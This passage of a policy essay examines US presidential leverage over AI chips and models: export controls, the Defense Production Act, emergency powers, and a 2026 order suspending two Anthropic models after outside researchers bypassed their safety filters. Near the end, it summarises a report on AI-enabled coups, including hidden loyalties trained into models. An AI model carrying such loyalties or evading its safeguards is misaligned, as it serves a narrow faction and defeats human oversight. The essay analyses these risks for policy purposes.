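Buyers could also train a model on many small clusters instead of one large one. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step, and a step may take only seconds. In distributed training, each cluster runs hundreds of steps on its own before exchanging anything.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Sending all of it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. That is far too slow if the sites have to do it after every 20-second training step, but adequate if they do it once every 500 steps, which gives them nearly three hours between exchanges. However, the copies of the model diverge while the sites work separately, and researchers are still learning how to combine them without losing quality. CSIS says that China is reportedly already training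 models across several data centers.

A developer that needs 14,000 chips still needs roughly 14,000 with distributed training, so the technique does little for a country that is short of chips. It mostly helps people get around limits on cluster size, such as the one on renting to Chinese companies. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the regular bursts of traffic that distributed training produces, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise them.

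Running a finished model is easier still, because people who download one need no chips for training. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Chinese company Moonshot AI scheduled the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model for release in July 2026. Users could run a compressed copy on two eight-chip servers.

### Waiting

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a state with a stockpile doesn't need to use it quickly, while a chip loses most of its value relative to newer chips within a decade. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied the data center GPUs that Nvidia released from the mid-2000s through 2025 and found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, and prices doubled about every five years.

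If those trends hold, a new chip in four years will calculate about 7 times as fast as today's but move data only 2.3 times as fast, and it will cost around 1.7 times as much. An old chip therefore falls behind quickly for training but much more slowly for running a finished model, where memory is often the limit. That may partly explain why old GPUs have held their prices. Power consumption doubled only every 15 years, so the new chip would also do nearly six times as many calculations for the same electricity. An owner with cheap power can tolerate an old chip's lower efficiency for a long time.

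Belfield argued that aging chips bring buyers back to their supplier every few years, but buyers can also switch suppliers when they replace chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's advantage, though not enough to shift the market. Neither helps a buyer the president has cut off, because both are American too. Huawei does help such a buyer, even if its chips are worse than Nvidia's best, as long as they are better than the ones Washington lets Nvidia sell.

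Loosening the controls makes that harder. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent change in the rules could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The numbers fit a move from the H20 to the H200. At raw calculation, Huawei's 910C is clearly better than an H20 but worse than an H200. A president who allows only H20 sales therefore leaves Huawei with an easy competitor. Allowing H200 sales to keep Huawei from supplying Chinese developers would give those developers much better chips than Huawei's.

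### Whether controls slow China down or speed it up

ASML calls the MATCH Act a terrible idea that would push China to develop its own chipmaking machines faster. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says China can't make its own chips without these machines and probably won't be able to for years. Neither is neutral, since ASML would lose sales under the bill and Mast wants it to pass.

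There is evidence that controls help Chinese chip companies find customers. According to Hart, Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000 percent in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, after Chinese technology companies moved their orders to domestic suppliers. The percentage is so large mainly because Biren had sold almost nothing before. Huawei's faster schedule also suggests that controls help Chinese chipmakers. But some of this would have happened without the AI chip controls, because China had been trying to make its own chips for years before the first ones in 2022, and Huawei began designing out American parts after the United States restricted its supplies in 2019.

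Huawei's limited chip output is evidence that the controls slow China down. The company has plenty of money, eager customers and a government that tells people to buy from it, yet it still can't make enough chips. I find this more persuasive than the revenue figures, because a company that could turn extra demand into extra chips would have done so by now.

A ban on chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many substitutes China can make. Banning chips while selling machines is therefore the worst combination for anyone who wants to slow China down, and it is roughly what happened for several years while Chinese factories bought DUV machines. A ban on machines also creates demand for Chinese machines, but those take much longer to develop. Press reports in late 2025 described a Chinese extreme ultraviolet prototype that produced the right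 light but had not yet made a working chip. The official goal was to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China could also find another way to make chips. CSIS cites electric cars as a warning, because China came to lead in them without ever mastering the combustion engine.

### How long the leverage may last

American control of chips no longer constrains anyone who only wants to run an existing model. The table above suggests that a government could use it to keep others from training a model as good as today's best for two to four years, or less if they can also buy faster chips. If chips keep improving at Nvidia's past rate, the slow case falls from 4.2 years to just under three.

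Keeping China far behind in total compute looks possible until around 2030, after the current presidential term ends. It may perhaps remain possible for some years afterward, because chipmakers have to learn to use a new lithography machine before they can produce in volume. But this depends on the Netherlands and Japan continuing to withhold their best machines, and on whether they keep repairing the older ones.

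Leverage over third countries could end sooner. Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states can't easily turn to Huawei today, because Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. But they don't need chips as good as Nvidia's. Most of them want to run models for their own companies and citizens, and Huawei's 910C can do that. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a president who threatens to hold up a license for Malaysia will have less leverage, because Malaysia could buy from Huawei instead, even if the best Chinese chip is still years behind the best American one.

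## What a president can order inside the United States, and what limits the power

American law applies to a data center in Virginia even if its chips were made abroad. But little of that law deals with chips. An American company needs no license to own or run AI chips, whereas nobody in the United States may hold more than trivial amounts of fissile material without one. A president who wants to seize computing power, direct it or switch it off has to find the authority in statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

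The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from 2024, goes through a long list of such statutes and concludes that a full licensing system for AI would need new legislation. Four of them could affect data centers:

| Statute | What has to come first | What it permits | Use on AI | Reach into a domestic data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A judgment that the order promotes national defense | Putting government orders first, allocating goods and services, demanding information | Reports from developers of large models, from 2024 | Good for orders and reports, doubtful for a shutdown |
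| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source | Blocking or regulating dealings that involve foreigners | Proposed checks on foreign cloud customers, 2024 | Only where a foreigner has an interest |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or national emergency | Closing or taking over certain radio devices | None | Doubtful |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | A finding of risk by the Commerce Department | Requiring licenses for exports, including some releases to foreigners at home | Chips since 2022, two models in June 2026 | Only through foreign users and staff |

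### Getting to the front of the line

The Defense Production Act, passed in the first year of the Korean War, lets the government place a "rated" order, which a supplier generally has to accept and fill before its unrated ones. Suppose the Energy Department wanted 100,000 Blackwell chips that Nvidia had promised to Microsoft. With a rated order, the department would pay the usual price and get them first, and the Act would protect Nvidia if Microsoft sued over the delay. The Institute for Law & AI notes a suggestion that the government could claim cloud computing the same way in a crisis.

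A rated order changes who gets the next batch of chips but can't increase its size. American suppliers must pass the rating on to their own suppliers, but the Act doesn't apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

The president can use this power very freely. The legal test, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), is whatever the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The statute defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security and space, according to the text reproduced by the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University.

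Allocation goes further by letting the government decide how a material is distributed across the whole market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. AI chips would probably pass the first test, since even the spy agencies couldn't get enough of them. The Institute for Law & AI describes how a president might use allocation as a partial licensing system, either by allocating chips only to companies that met safety requirements or by ordering companies that didn't meet them to put other work first. It calls the idea unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely.

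Administrations have almost never used allocation since the Cold War. The Institute says that none has, but in April 2020 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used it to keep exporters from shipping masks and gloves abroad.

None of these powers is well suited to turning machines off. When President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report to the government, critics objected that the Act covers production, not restriction. According to the Institute's memo, that objection is weak against a reporting rule. It would be stronger against an order to stop production. Biden's rule covered the training of the largest models, their security and the results of safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun collecting the reports. Trump revoked Biden's order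 a year later, on his first day back in office.

Congress can let most of the Act lapse by not renewing it. That happened in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the lapse. The next expiry date was September 30, 2026. Congress has presumably extended the Act, because Trump invoked it on October 22 to expand oil production (EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026)). The same week, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the Act was going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

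A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would allow rated orders only after a declared emergency or disaster. Text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also limit control over civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The time limit would matter more than the declaration requirement, because presidents declare emergencies easily.

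### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It was the main or only basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that the Institute for Law & AI counts between 1976 and 2024. A president could use it to bar a Chinese company from renting chips in Ohio, and perhaps to freeze a data center that a foreign fund owned. It gives the president little power over an American company that runs its own machines for American customers. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model suited to cyberattacks.

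Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to letting the president shut off AI chips. In a proclaimed emergency, the president may close or take over any device that can emit radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added the words about devices in 1951 so that enemy bombers couldn't steer by American transmitters. A chip running at two gigahertz emits faint radiation in that range, but a pilot couldn't navigate by it. The Institute thinks the definition could arguably cover most servers, though it doubts that courts would agree. A neighboring clause on wire communication fits a data center's cables better, but the president can use it only during a war or the threat of one.

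### The steel mills

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was hours away, and American troops were fighting in Korea. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies went to court at once, and 55 days after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

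Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the order had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. In his view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle strikes and had decided against it.

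The Defense Production Act had a procedure for requisitioning property in 1952, but Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome and slow. Congress let that procedure expire in 1953, so a president who sent marshals to take over a data center today would have less statutory authority to cite than Truman had. A clause in the military draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces, but it concerns factories that make goods, and a court might not apply it to computing. Presidents had so much power over fissile material because Congress gave it to them in 1946, and Congress has passed no such act for chips.

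*Youngstown* also protects only a company that is willing to sue. The steel companies sued, but the first AI company to receive a comparable order chose to negotiate.

### Eighteen days in June

The order came under ECRA, the export statute. ECRA has one important use inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

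On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it chips, then found a way around some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it.

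The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate, according to a Politico story cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up a few minor flaws. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws when it later tested them. Anthropic had a product to defend, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government has published nothing comparable.

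The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, the kind BIS had used to stop Nvidia's chip sales. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

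Two weeks later, a second letter allowed approved organizations to access Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models.

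In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep to the agreement. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes early access to new models for government testers, staff to work with them and "a significant compute allocation". Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often.

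Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the directive to Anthropic amounted to just that. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

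Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process (S&P Global (2026)).

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

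The weakest part of the legal case is probably the claim that remote access to a model is an "export". A user abroad sends a question to a server in the United States and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release of it. The bureau's older opinions on cloud computing support the same reading. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. When BIS restricted overseas data centers in November, it still did not treat renting out chips as an export, so Commerce seems to have taken opposite views of remote access within five months.

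In Commerce's favor, access to a model may transfer some of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein, a law professor, adds that the replies themselves might count as controlled technology if they contain the information someone needs to build hacking tools. He calls Commerce's legal authority plausible. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular replies.

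The order was also far broader than the regulation behind it, which concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence and does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian lawyer. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce normally uses such letters to control dealings with particular suspect buyers, and calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

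Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House objected to the procedure. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the steps that ECRA requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, which include consulting other departments and notifying the public. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review, and that an is-informed letter doesn't need one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications, therefore had no formal say in an order that affected users worldwide.

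IEEPA would have been an even less secure basis. It doesn't let presidents restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might well qualify.

No court ruled on any of this before the controls ended, and a judge may decide that Legion's case is now moot. ECRA's exemption from most court review would have made it a hard case anyway. The order probably falls in Jackson's uncertain middle category, because Congress was still considering whether to grant the power and had not refused it. HSF Kramer advises companies in Anthropic's position that negotiating may get faster and better results than suing. That is sensible advice for a company, but if every company negotiates, no court will decide how far the power extends.

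### What gave the order its force

The Commerce Department did not have to send anyone to a data center. The chips that had been running Fable 5 could run Anthropic's older models a minute later, and the letter placed no duty on the companies that owned the chips. The letter's force came from Anthropic's legal and financial position. Anthropic is an American company, and its managers could go to prison for willfully violating ECRA. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

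The same letter would have done very little against Moonshot AI in China, or against any model that people had already downloaded. The executive demonstrated jurisdiction over a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. For many purposes, that power over AI is better than control of chips, because officials can aim it at one model and leave everything else running.

Hardware may still have helped make the order effective. Serving hundreds of millions of people takes so many chips that no company could do it in secret, or move the work overnight to a country where an American order has no effect. If a laptop could have run Fable 5 as well as a data center does, Anthropic's customers would have had copies at home, and an order to the company would have come too late.

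### If a company refused

If Anthropic had kept its models running, the Commerce Department could have asked a judge for an injunction and referred the company's managers for prosecution, but both would have taken days or longer. Officials could meanwhile have called Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips Anthropic uses and could each have cut it off in minutes. Export rules forbid anyone to service an item once they know it is involved in a violation, so both companies would have been taking a legal risk by keeping Anthropic online.

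This route doesn't work against Google itself, Meta or SpaceXAI, because they own the chips that run their models. The government would have to approach the power company or send marshals, and it would need a court order or a statute for either. The bulk of the machines, which Sastry and colleagues emphasize, would then help the government, because the company couldn't hide them or carry them away.

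Control of hardware would also help against people who aren't afraid of the law. Thieves who had stolen a model's weights would ignore a legal order, but they would still need chips to run the model. Officials might also want to check that a company had stopped a training run as promised. A drop in the building's electricity use would be some evidence, although the company could be running something else.

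Hardware matters most when the president wants computing power and not just obedience. The president's best tool for getting it is the rated order. Anthropic's promise of a compute allocation suggests that a company may also offer the government time on its machines to get an order lifted.

### Too much power for one office

All of this took place under a law that barely applied. If Congress passed a law controlling chips inside the United States as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled uranium, a president could decide who was allowed to use them.

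The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how a president could abuse even the current system. The administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. It could therefore give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never know. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, but it concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It objects to one person exercising this power in secret, and wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. The libertarian Cato Institute, which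 rarely agrees with the Center about regulation, also wants Congress to set the rules.

A more alarming version of the argument appears in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Until now, anyone seizing a state has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a leader who controlled them would need far fewer people. The report warns of systems built to obey one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer could train into a model, and a small group gaining exclusive access to the strongest models. A president who controlled the supply of chips could create that exclusive access by keeping computing power from everyone who might resist.

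Some opponents of strict AI controls conclude that the controls could be more dangerous than the AI they are supposed to restrain, because a leader could use them to stay in power permanently. The risk is greater if a country builds the system while its democratic institutions are already weakening. Nobody can reliably estimate either danger. But the opponents are right that people who propose such controls often compare the risk of AI with the drawbacks of delay and leave out the risk posed by the office in charge.

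The usual reply is that leaving compute alone also concentrates power, because a government that can't restrain AI companies has to trust them. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and nobody elected their managers. Anthropic drew up its own list of approved users for Mythos 5 before Commerce did. The Forethought report names company executives, along with heads of state and generals, among the people who might use AI to take power.

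The two dangers differ somewhat, however. The companies compete with one another, and none of them can imprison a rival's managers. Voters can remove a president, but only a president commands the police and the army. A president who can block any company's model is a check on the companies. But if the president can also choose which companies get chips, he or she may come to favor one, and then neither the president nor that company restrains the other.

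### Safeguards and the bills before Congress

Sastry and colleagues want more regulation of compute but warn that governments could misuse it. They would exempt small-scale computing and non-AI chips, and use methods that protect users' privacy. They would use controls on compute only for dangers that governments can't deal with after the fact, and regularly review the list of controlled hardware so that it doesn't grow to cover ordinary computers. Their most demanding suggestion, the multi-party lock on large training runs, would also limit the president.

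The Forethought report focuses more on the models, recommending that developers train them to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and that no single group have sole access to the strongest systems. The Center for American Progress wants public disclosure of any order against a model, a right to challenge the order in court, and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. Anthropic has asked for a process in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order met almost none of these standards. Its text became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, and the official who issued it also decided when to lift it.

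Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep regulating a developer that the federal government favored.

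Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Applying the same requirement to every developer is fairer than sending a letter to one, but every release would depend on one department. The Center for American Progress mentions Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to address the problem. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. If a regulator can block models, having no fixed standard to apply may give it more discretion than strict standards would.

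The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. These evaluators would give officials better evidence than a report from a competitor's researchers. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, a larger power than any Commerce claimed in June. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this winter, is-informed letters would remain the executive's quickest tool until the middle of 2028.

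All three bills would give the new powers to a regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter and whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. That would reduce the president's control over the decision, though perhaps not by much, since the Trump administration has argued that presidents may dismiss such commissioners at will.
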